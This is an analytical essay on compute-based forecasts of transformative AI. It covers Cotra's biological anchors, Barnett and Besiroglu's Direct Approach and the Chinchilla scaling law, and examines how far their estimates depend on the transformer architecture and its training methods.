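# How far compute estimates for transformative AI depend on the transformer paradigm lasting

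## Two ways to estimate the computation that transformative AI needs

Transformative AI means AI that changes the world economy, or the pace of science, on the scale of the industrial revolution. The best-known quantitative forecasts of its arrival rest on a single quantity, the amount of computation needed to train it. Computation is useful for forecasting because engineers can count it and its price has followed long trends. Training with more compute, power and data has also consistently led to better performance, according to *AI scaling*, a collection of data and analysis from Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in the field.

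Forecasters have two ways to estimate the computation that transformative AI needs. For a top-down estimate, they extrapolate from measurements of how existing AI models improve as they grow. For a brain-based estimate, they start from the computation done by a human brain, by a human brain over a lifetime, or by animal brains over all of evolution. Nearly all of today's leading models are transformers and are trained in broadly similar ways. Both the transformer and these training methods may be replaced before transformative AI arrives, and some parts of each kind of estimate would then no longer hold.

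### The basic terms

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets these numbers by comparing the network's output for an example with the right answer, then shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky likens this to a massive amount of trial and error, in which a network learning to tell dogs from cats might go through a million labelled photographs.

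The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run, while the speed of a chip or a brain is a number of FLOP per second. For language models a simple rule gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token in training, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

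The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets the network draw on every earlier token in a text, with more or less weight, as it processes the current one. Developers first pretrain a transformer to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The loss is its average prediction error per token, calculated as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The training recipe consists of the data, the objective, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the split between model size and data. Together with the architecture, it determines what a given amount of compute achieves.

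Loss falls with scale in a regular way. A scaling law, as Kempner Institute's *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* defines it, is an empirically observed relationship that predicts a model's performance, usually its loss, from the number of parameters and the size of the training dataset. The law that matters most for top-down estimates comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla:

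L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to a set of training runs. With α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28, a tenfold increase in parameters shrinks the middle term by a little more than half, and a tenfold increase in data shrinks the last term by a little less than half. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) had already reported curves of this general shape, a power law plus a constant, for transformers trained on images, video, image-text pairs and mathematical problems.

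Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do. Researchers have tended to doubt that scores on actual tasks can be forecast reliably from scale, but Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a simple power law that relates accuracy on several popular benchmarks directly to training compute.

### One estimate of each kind

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a "transformative model" with the methods of 2020. She meant a single model that, run as many copies, would affect the world at least as profoundly as the industrial revolution did. Her anchors are biological quantities that might be comparable to the computation needed for training. She gives about 65% of her probability to the neural-network anchors, which start from the brain's speed in FLOP per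 second and estimate how much training a neural network of roughly that speed would need.

The medians for these anchors run from about 10^31 to about 10^38 FLOP. Nearly all of that spread comes from the effective horizon length, which is how much experience a model must process to get one useful learning signal. It could be about a second if the crucial training resembles next-word prediction, or several years if the model has to acquire abilities that evolution selected for over whole generations. Cotra also considered the computation a brain does as a person grows up, about 10^24 FLOP before she adjusted it upward, and the computation done by all animal brains since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. She assigned a 10% probability to all of her anchors being too low.

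The top-down example is partly a reaction to Cotra's work. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, trace the brain comparison back to Good in 1966 and Moravec in 1998, and object that Cotra's version yields a distribution more than 20 orders of magnitude wide (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). They also object that such forecasts cover only the arrival of human-level AI, with no intermediate milestones for checking them against progress along the way. Their own method, the Direct Approach, extrapolates the Hoffmann law to the point where an expert judge could no longer reliably tell a model's writing from human writing over a long text, such as a scientific paper. They reason that a model this good at imitation must be at least as competent as the people it imitates. They call the result a soft upper bound because an AI system might do transformative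 work without imitating anyone.

Barnett published his own estimate later that year in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. His distribution centres around 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and has a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. If it is roughly bell-shaped on a log scale, about two thirds of it lies between 10^29 and 10^35 FLOP. He defines transformative AI more concretely than Cotra does, as arriving in the first year after 2022 in which gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, or in which fewer than a billion biological humans remain alive.

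Barnett's central estimate falls near the low end of Cotra's range of medians, but the comparison is not quite fair because his estimate assumes the algorithms of 2023 and hers assumes those of 2020. Every compute requirement depends on the methods of a particular year, so brain-based estimates depend on present-day methods, as top-down ones do.

### From a requirement to a date

Neither number is yet a forecast of when. To get a date, forecasters compare the requirement with the computation a developer could bring to one training run, year by year. Epoch AI built an interactive version of the Direct Approach in which the steps are easy to follow:

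1. Project how much money the largest training run will cost, with a ceiling set by some share of the world economy.
2. Project how many FLOP a dollar buys. Multiplying the two gives physical compute.
3. Multiply again by the savings from better algorithms since a reference year. The product is effective compute, the amount of physical compute that would do the same job with the old algorithms.
4. Find the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement.

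A computer repeats this many times, drawing each input at random from a distribution, and the share of runs in which supply has reached the requirement by a given year is the estimated probability of transformative AI by then. Cotra's procedure is nearly the same. She used algorithmic progress to lower the requirement over time, while Epoch AI uses it to raise the supply, but the arithmetic comes out alike. Rohin Shah describes her inputs in a summary posted under her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), and they differ from Epoch AI's mostly in detail.

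| Input | Biological anchors (2020) | Direct Approach model (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion in 2025, doubling about every 2 years; ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP | $61 million in 2023; ceiling most likely between 0.01% and 1.5% of gross world product |
| Hardware price | FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years | About 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2023, then the trend in top chips plus gains from specialization |
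| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years, up to a limit | About a factor of 2.5 a year in computer vision, rescaled for transformative models, up to a limit |
| Median year | 2052 | 2029 |

The median years are estimates of when enough compute will be available, which may not be when transformative AI appears. Developers also need data, training environments and human feedback, and regulation or a war could delay them. Barnett, who started from nearly the same compute requirement as the interactive model, put his median at 2045 after allowing for delays and for the chance that the model is wrong.

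The inputs for 2023 give a rough estimate of how much an error in the requirement matters. A budget of $61 million at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar buys about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, some 6.6 orders of magnitude below Barnett's 10^32. The gap closes around 2035 if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and around 2029 if it grows 10.7-fold. For as long as such growth lasts, a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by a little under two years at the slower rate and by about one year at the faster rate.

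Those two rates come from a real forecasting error. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander reviewed a report card that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later model built on hers, had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but they underestimated algorithmic progress. They had expected it to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and it made training about three times as efficient. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months, and had then assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

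This error matters because ordinary changes of method affect the forecast date through algorithmic progress. It also affects how Barnett's number compares with Cotra's. If training became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2023, then 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms corresponds to nearly 3 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is well inside Cotra's range.

### What could happen to a number when the paradigm changes

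That conversion works only if the change of method amounts to a multiplier. Cotra distinguished steady improvement in architectures and learning algorithms from breakthroughs that would make an impossibly expensive project feasible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued against her that some paradigm shift would make the whole calculation obsolete, and that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent such a shift. In February 2026, Alexander judged that this had not happened yet. He did see a kink in the trend around 2024, when models began to use extra computation while answering, but thought it was probably too small to be noticeable against a gap of many orders of magnitude.

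Here, a paradigm change means a change of architecture, objective or training method large enough that curves fitted to the old method may not describe the new one. The candidates are a replacement for the transformer, a much better training recipe, very large-scale reinforcement learning, and an entirely different kind of learning. For each of these changes, there are three possible verdicts on any number in a forecast.

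- The number **survives** if it still holds. An architecture that reached the same loss as the transformer for the same compute would leave Barnett's 10^32 where it is.
- It is **adjusted** if a known factor corrects it. A recipe that did the same job for a tenth of the compute at every scale would turn 10^32 into 10^31 and bring the date forward by a year or two.
- It is **void** if the quantity it measured no longer bears on the goal. Suppose developers found a route to competence that did not go through predicting human text. The compute at which a transformer's loss reaches a given level would be exactly what it was before, and nobody trying to date transformative AI would have a use for it.

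The middle case depends on the factor being known. A factor that changes with scale can still be used to correct the estimate if someone has measured how it changes. But if the only measurements come from runs a million times smaller than the one in question, it is debatable whether anyone knows the factor.

Top-down estimates may depend on the transformer less, and brain-based estimates more, than most people who compare them presume. The usual presumption is that only top-down estimates depend on it, and the forecasters' own remarks give this decent support. Barnett and Besiroglu concede that the Hoffmann law, strictly, applies only to the model and dataset from which it was derived, and Cotra started from computation because she found it more comparable across architectures than the number of parameters. But to get from the brain's speed to a training requirement, Cotra assumed a network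 with about as many parameters as one would get by scaling up the largest architectures of 2020, and she named transformers as the example. Barnett also pointed to evidence that power-law scaling occurs across different architectures and kinds of data, so a successor to the transformer might require little more than new constants in the formula.

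## What an estimate from scaling laws takes for granted

In the Direct Approach, Barnett and Besiroglu first work out how closely a model's text must match human text to get past the expert judge, a step that would apply to any machine that writes. They then use the Hoffmann formula to find the training compute at which a model gets that close, and most of the dependence on today's paradigm comes from this formula.

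### A judge who reads token by token

They argue that imitation can stand in for competence because a judge could use any defect in a model's competence to tell it apart from a human. But a model can be competent without imitating humans well. For example, a program can play superb Go in a style that no human would mistake for human play.

The measure of success is k-performance, the average amount of a model's output that a judge must see before she can reliably distinguish it from a human expert's. A chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves would usually get through a whole game against a grandmaster undetected, because most games end sooner. For text, k is measured in tokens.

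The calculation of k starts with an ideal judge who knows, at every point in a text, how likely a human and the model would each be to write any given next token. She starts at even odds that the writer is human, and each token multiplies those odds by the human's probability divided by the model's. A token that a human would choose with probability 0.2 and the model with probability 0.1 therefore doubles the odds. She stops when she is confident enough, a procedure that the statistician Abraham Wald analysed in 1945. For 90% confidence that the writer is human, she needs odds of 9 to 1. Taking natural logarithms lets her add evidence instead of multiplying it, and her threshold becomes ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. A nat is the unit of evidence on this scale, and language-model loss is measured in the same unit.

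The average evidence per token is a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's. An identity links it to the loss:

loss = entropy of human text + divergence of the model from human text

Entropy here is the unpredictability that remains even for a reader who knows all the human probabilities exactly. If the irreducible loss E equals this entropy, the reducible loss L − E is the divergence, and for a judge who wants 90% confidence

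k ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

Text from a model whose loss is 0.22 nats above the irreducible loss can be distinguished from human text after about ten tokens. If the gap is 0.00022 nats, this takes about 10,000 tokens.

This treats language as a stationary ergodic process: its statistics do not drift, and a long enough sample displays all of them, so the evidence per token settles to a steady average. It also ignores the difference between two averages. The loss gives the evidence per token when a human wrote the text. When the model wrote it, the judge collects evidence at a different rate, which the scaling law does not give. The two rates are nearly equal if the model is close to human in every respect. But if a model wrote one sentence every hundred pages that no human would write, its loss would barely change, and the judge would identify it as soon as she reached that sentence. Sempere (2023),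 in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, published on Epoch AI's own site, raises a similar case, a model that nearly always passes but has occasional clear tells, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures.

Human judges are far from ideal, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence by a constant, the slowdown factor. With a slowdown of 50, a judge needs 50 times more text than an ideal judge would, which is the same on average as noticing only one clue in 50. They proposed measuring the factor by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to announce quickly and accurately when they were 90% sure of its source. Lacking such data, Epoch AI polled its own staff for the interactive model and got a median of 53.1, with a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th of 290. Sempere found the constant irritating because a judge who knew she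 was slow could correct for it. He suspected that people also make errors by counting evidence toward the wrong side.

### From nats to FLOP

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the formula to the results of over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. With their published coefficients it reads

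L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They interpret the first term as the loss of an ideal process that generates text, which "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". The second is the additional loss of a perfectly trained transformer with only N parameters. The third is the loss added by stopping after a finite amount of training on a finite sample.

Many combinations of N and D give the same loss. Training compute, 6 × N × D, is lowest when the two shrinking terms are in the ratio 0.28 to 0.34, so that model size accounts for about 45% of the reducible loss and data for about 55%. The calculation below is for a judge who wants 90% confidence and reads 10,000 tokens.

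1. The reducible loss may be at most 2.2 / 10,000, or 0.00022 nats per token.
2. Model size gets 0.000099 of this and data gets 0.00012.
3. Solving 406.4/N^0.34 = 0.000099 gives about 3 × 10^19 parameters, and 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.00012 gives about 2 × 10^23 tokens.
4. Six times their product is about 4 × 10^43 FLOP.

If the judge needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, the reducible loss can be as high as 0.011 nats per token. The same steps then give about 3 × 10^14 parameters, 2 × 10^17 tokens and 3 × 10^32 FLOP. Barnett and Besiroglu also give a more exact expression that allows for wrong verdicts. It replaces 2.2 nats with 1.76, which makes both compute estimates about four times larger. Very roughly, the estimates are 10^43 to 10^44 FLOP for the ideal judge and 10^32 to 10^33 FLOP for the slower one.

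The slowdown of 50 is illustrative. It is close to the poll's median, but the poll recorded guesses, and the compute requirement is extremely sensitive to them. Under the published exponents, the reducible loss falls only as the 0.154th power of compute, so shrinking it tenfold takes about three million times as much compute. Doubling the slowdown lowers the requirement about 90-fold. For 10,000 tokens, the requirement falls from about 10^37 FLOP at the poll's 15th percentile to less than 10^28 at its 85th, even if the scaling law holds.

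The length of text, k, matters just as much. Epoch AI anchored k to the average scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, but used a wide distribution with an 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that distribution, combined with the median slowdown, gives about 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, so it then moves every value two sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP on a log scale, which turns 3 × 10^34 into about 5 × 10^31.

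*Now THIS is forecasting*, Convergence Analysis' 2024 walk-through of the method, uses the interactive model to translate some of this into dates. The median year was then 2033. Requiring a language model to pass as human over about ten times as much text moved the median to 2057. Assuming that judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076.

### One architecture, several curves

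Even with the architecture held fixed, different teams' fits of the formula give different results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, a group that included both creators of the Direct Approach, reconstructed 240 of the original data points in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) by reading positions and colours off a published chart. The published curve fitted these points badly. Much of the misfit came from rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28. The original team's fitting program had also stopped too early, as that team later confirmed, and the team's error bars were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected floor is 1.82 and the exponents are 0.348 and 0.366.

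Two more fits use other data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on C4, a public collection of web pages, with the two exponents constrained to be equal. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 transformers on computer code. The last two columns below repeat the worked example (10,000 tokens at 90% confidence) with the coefficients from each fit.

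| Fit | Data | Floor E | Exponents (size, data) | FLOP, ideal judge | FLOP, judge needing 50 times the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Web pages, books, news, some code | 1.69 | 0.34, 0.28 | 4 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^32 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | The same runs, refitted | 1.82 | 0.35, 0.37 | 6 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^30 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | Web pages (C4) | 1.87 | 0.35, 0.35 | 9 × 10^39 | 2 × 10^30 |
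| Luo and colleagues | Code | 0.22 | 0.49, 0.30 | 1 × 10^34 | 7 × 10^24 |

Refitting the same runs lowers the compute requirement more than a hundredfold for the slower judge and about 6,000-fold for the ideal one. The C4 fit gives nearly the same result, which is mildly reassuring. When Convergence Analysis ran the original and corrected coefficients through a version of Epoch AI's full calculation, the correction lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

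All these answers also lie far outside the range of the measurements. The largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments used 3 × 10^21 FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below even the slower judge's requirement. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the best achievable loss did not follow a perfectly straight line on logarithmic axes, so projections from very small models differed from those from larger ones, and they left this for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the formula to the lower-compute runs in their data and uses it to predict the higher-compute ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

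In his post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett lists extrapolation over many orders of magnitude among the method's weaknesses and notes that biological anchors rely on it too. Sempere thought most of the uncertainty would come from this extrapolation. He called the approach elegant and recommended publication, but described its output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound, which holds if scaling laws continue as they have. He was content with such a forecast as long as readers knew about the condition.

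### Where the transformer and its recipe enter

The calculation takes five things from today's paradigm: the exponents, the floor E, the models' training text, the objective of imitating that text, and the use of training compute as the only input. The exponents affect the result most. Suppose a new architecture matched the transformer at the compute of the Chinchilla model, about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, but had exponents 10% larger. By the published law, it would reach the slower judge's target with about a sixth of the compute the transformer would need, and the ideal judge's with about a sixtieth.

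Hoffmann and colleagues regarded the exponents as dependent on the method. Theory for simple two-layer networks suggests an exponent of one half for model size, and one half is also the usual theoretical limit for data. They measured lower exponents for both and urged future models and training approaches to increase them. Exponents differ even among transformers. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) fitted the loss of six public model families on the same recent web text, with the loss floor fixed at a common value, and found size exponents from 0.19 to 0.31. Their fits use model size alone, so the exponents also reflect any differences in the amount or kind of training data. This gives forecasters little reassurance, because data is also part of the method.

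There is also a serious argument that the data exponent comes mostly from language itself. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that words far apart in a text are only weakly correlated. In a small dataset, chance fluctuations hide these correlations, so a model can learn to use only the last few words. More data lets it use words further back. How fast the loss falls as the dataset grows then depends on two properties of the text: how quickly correlations fade with distance, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable with more context. The predicted exponent is the second rate divided by twice the first. This gives 0.325 / (2 × 0.88), or about 0.185, for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and about 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both predictions, which use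 no adjustable parameters, agree with the learning curves of transformers that the team trained from scratch.

If that theory holds at large scale, many deep architectures would share one data exponent. A successor to the transformer would then change the data term only by a constant factor, which a forecaster could measure with little compute. However, the tests covered dependencies over a few tens of tokens, while the worked example concerns 10,000. Cagnetta and colleagues also say that an undiscovered class of architectures might have better exponents. On artificial data with a simple hierarchical structure, convolutional networks, which predate transformers, already learn from fewer examples.

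### Whether the floor belongs to language

The formula for k works only if E is the entropy of human text. A commenter under Barnett's post objected that E is only the loss that one architecture, with one training regime, approaches on one distribution of data, and that other architectures would approach different losses. Barnett agreed, but replied that E should still correspond to the entropy of language if the model can represent a large enough range of functions, much as one can define entropy as the limit of ever more capable predictors. He conceded that transformers might never converge to that entropy, and gave their limited context window as a reason to expect that they would not.

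The literature supports Barnett's definition of irreducible loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define it as independent of the model. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) likewise derives a floor that depends only on the task, so adding parameters or training data does not lower it. The floor does fall when the model receives more relevant context. Hoffmann and colleagues' definition refers to predictions from a limited stretch of preceding text, so a model with a longer context window has a lower floor. This creates a mismatch in the Direct Approach. A judge who has read 10,000 tokens may notice a contradiction with an early page that is now outside the model's window, and the reducible loss does not reflect that evidence.

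Cagnetta and colleagues found some experimental support for the idea that entropy is a property of the text. They measured how prediction error falls as the context grows for several kinds of transformer, for Mamba (a design without attention), and for a method based on counting word sequences. With enough data, all of them approached the same curve, though again only over short contexts.

But the number in a forecast comes from a fit, and on this point the commenter has the stronger argument. Sempere called E a "dangling parameter" because one can estimate it only together with the other parameters. Fits to the same runs have given both 1.69 and 1.82. For code, Luo and colleagues got 0.22 from the Hoffmann formula and zero from a more flexible one that fitted their results better. The flexible formula predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens would reach a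 loss of about 0.16, well below the supposed floor of 0.22. The entropy of code cannot be zero either, because programmers have some free choice of variable names. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, working with dozens of models in November 2026, could only place the floor for recent web text between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte. At roughly four bytes per token, that range is about 0.3 nats per token wide.

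These errors are large compared with the differences in loss that the Direct Approach needs to resolve. The slower judge's whole allowance is 0.011 nats per token, while the standard error on the corrected E is 0.03. Suppose the true entropy of text were 0.03 nats below the best loss any transformer could reach. An ideal judge would then catch an infinitely large transformer after about 73 tokens, and a judge needing 50 times as much text would catch it after about 3,700. No amount of compute would let a transformer go undetected for 10,000 tokens, so the estimate of 10^32 would be for a target that transformers cannot reach. Another architecture might reach it easily. If a model of any design had a lower loss on the same text than the transformer's fitted floor, that floor could not be the entropy, since no predictor can beat entropy on average.

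### The text, the objective and the single input

Barnett and Besiroglu want a model that can write scientific papers, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on a mixture that was 45% web pages from one collection, 30% books, and the rest news, other web pages, code and Wikipedia. They repeated part of their analysis on C4 and on code from GitHub, and concluded that their results did not depend on the dataset. However, they had tested how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, not what loss a given amount of compute achieves. Even the best division may vary with the data. At a budget of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, Luo and colleagues got a lower loss on code with 150 tokens per parameter than with the 20 that suits ordinary text.

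Their fit also gives an odd result in the table, where 7 × 10^24 FLOP is enough to produce code that the slower judge could not recognise within 10,000 tokens. Epoch AI puts the largest training run of 2023 higher, at about 10^25 FLOP. One obstacle is that this would take about 37 trillion tokens of code, roughly 40 times the team's entire training corpus. It is also likely that either the floor is too high, which makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is, or a slowdown of 50 is wrong for programmers reading programs. Whatever the cause, switching from web text to code changes the estimate by about five orders of magnitude, with the architecture still a transformer.

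An important scientific paper contains something that earlier papers did not, so a good imitation of the existing literature may not include it. The commenter who criticized the floor also raised this objection, and Sempere wondered whether texts with new discoveries violate the assumption that language is ergodic. Barnett describes his target as a model that can think reliably over long sequences. This is a looser standard than copying the distribution of papers, but the mathematics covers only that kind of copying.

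The estimate also depends on imitation, because reducible loss measures ability only by measuring distance from human text. Some changes to the training objective preserve this connection. Diffusion language models typically fill in missing words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) finds that they follow the same formula with similar exponents, although the best division of compute gives them 2.2 to 6.7 times more data and a correspondingly smaller model. An objective that rewards correct answers, however, can make a model both more capable and easier to tell from a person, in which case k-performance would fall as competence rose. Barnett himself called his reading of loss "somewhat dubious" and thought that benchmark results might have to replace it.

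Finally, the formula's only input is training compute. It leaves out the computation a model uses while answering and the tools and documents it consults, which can matter a good deal. Hoffmann and colleagues mention work on transformers that retrieve passages from a large collection, which in effect increased the data seen in training about tenfold. The formula also assumes a new token at every step. For the slower judge, that means about 2 × 10^17 tokens, some 130,000 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. Epoch AI's multiplier for algorithmic progress converts each improvement in method into extra training compute and does not change the shape of the curve.

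## Turning a change of method into a compute multiplier

The conversion factor is the compute-equivalent gain. If a new method reaches an old method's performance with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3. Tom Davidson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2023 as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes it a function of compute, f(C), where the new method needs C / f(C) FLOP to match what the old method achieves with C FLOP. The method can be an architecture or any part of the training recipe.

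If f is constant, one measurement at any scale is enough, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains. If f varies, researchers have to measure it at many scales. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, and saw little benefit. It became important as models grew. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, helped at every size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) sorts improvements into these two types and adds that the benefits of the scale-dependent type tend to build up gradually, with no single threshold.

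### What a new method can do to a scaling curve

The simplest change moves the whole curve sideways, so that f is the same at every scale and the old estimate is adjusted by that factor. Most refinements to the transformer since 2017 seem to be of this kind. Gundlach and colleagues removed several of them at once, including the newer ways of encoding word positions and normalizing activations, and the scaling exponent hardly changed. But a forecaster cannot simply multiply the published gains together. The separate gains from all the changes the team tested multiply to 21.7, but the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9.

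A new method can also make the curve steeper. Suppose the old method's reducible loss falls as the 0.05th power of compute and the new method's as the 0.06th, and the curves meet at 10^22 FLOP. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (C / 10^22)^(1 − 0.05/0.06) = (C / 10^22)^(1/6)

| FLOP needed on the old curve | FLOP needed on the new curve | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3 × 10^19 | 0.3 |
| 10^22 | 10^22 | 1 |
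| 10^24 | 5 × 10^23 | 2.2 |
| 10^32 | 2 × 10^30 | 46 |
| 10^43 | 3 × 10^39 | 3,200 |

A laboratory that compared the two methods at 10^19 FLOP would have rejected the new one, even though it is better at larger scales. At 10^24 FLOP, the new method appears to halve the compute needed. The small difference in exponent has a large effect only at the scales considered in transformative AI forecasts.

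We can therefore use a steeper curve to adjust the old estimate only if we know the exponents very precisely. If the new exponent were really 0.058 or 0.062, the gain at 10^24 would still be about 2, but the gain at 10^32 would be 24 or 86, respectively. If the exponent doubled to 0.10, the gain at 10^32 would be 100,000.

Gains can grow with scale even when the exponent stays the same. Until 2022, developers followed a scaling rule that put too much of the compute budget into model size and too little into data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that correcting the rule was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 for a model the size of GPT-2 and by about 4 for PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

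Lowering the floor of the curve is harder to detect. At Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss is about 0.25 nats per token under the published Hoffmann law. A method with the same exponents and a floor 0.01 nats lower would have a gain of only about 1.3 there, which is easy to mistake for an ordinary refinement. At the slower judge's target, 0.011 nats above the old floor, the gain would be nearly 70, and for any target at or below the old floor it would be infinite. A forecast with a fixed target loss can still be adjusted for this. The Direct Approach, however, sets its target relative to the entropy of human text, and a method that got below the old floor with the same text and context would show that the forecaster's estimate of that entropy was too high. The 10^32 figure would then be void until someone estimated the entropy better.

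Finally, a change of method can mean that training compute is no longer the important input, or that loss is no longer the important measure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, lists several changes that its author does not think can be quantified as efficiency gains: training on human feedback, reasoning at length before answering, handling images, and using tools. If such changes decide when transformative AI arrives, an estimate read from the old curve no longer applies. Some people do convert such changes into compute. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with much higher running costs. Such an equivalence applies only to the tests used to estimate it, and if no amount of pretraining would reach the same score, no finite multiplier can express the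 gain.

### How forecasts use a yearly rate

Nobody can write down f(C) for a method that does not exist yet, so forecasters assume that improvements will keep arriving and that their combined gain will grow at a fairly steady rate. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that this is a simplification, because the same gain applies to every target only if each improvement moves the curve sideways without tilting it.

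The interactive version of the Direct Approach starts from the rate in image recognition, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. The adjustment for transformative models and the ceiling on the total gain come from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The technical appendix gives a somewhat higher base rate, centred on 0.55. With the median staff guesses, this gives a gain of about 2.3-fold a year, slowing as the total nears a ceiling of about five orders of magnitude. In any one run of the simulation, the gain depends only on the calendar year, so it is the same for a requirement of 10^28 FLOP as for one of 10^36.

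Cotra set a separate rate of improvement and ceiling for each of her anchors. For the short-horizon network, the compute requirement halved every three years, up to a total improvement of about two orders of magnitude. For the long-horizon network and the evolution anchor, it halved every two years, up to about four and five orders of magnitude respectively. At these rates, reaching the ceilings would take 20 to 33 years. The ceilings still matter because they come close to excluding a paradigm change. Under the short-horizon anchor, no future method would be much more than a hundred times as efficient as the methods of 2020. If efficiency tripled every year, developers would reach that limit in a little over four years.

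Ho and colleagues collected the historical data that Cotra lacked. They took results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard text benchmarks and fitted a version of the Hoffmann formula to them. Their version replaces the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with effective numbers that grow exponentially with the year of publication, even if the actual numbers stay the same. They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of about 2.7 times a year. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the total gain is about 22,000 times. Physical compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold.

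A better architecture would affect top-down and brain-based forecasts through this same multiplier. The brain-based forecasts include Davidson's later model and GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that both took their compute requirement from Cotra's method.

### Why the biological anchors date came out too late

In his review for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judges that correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations. Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model and got a date of 2030.

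The image-classifier study that Cotra relied on found that, by 2019, it took 44 times less compute to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. Software for linear programming, a standard type of optimization problem, had improved at a similar pace for 21 years. Cotra expected slower progress on a transformative model, and her reasons were sensible. Large groups of researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark, but nobody could yet test an improvement on a transformative model. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

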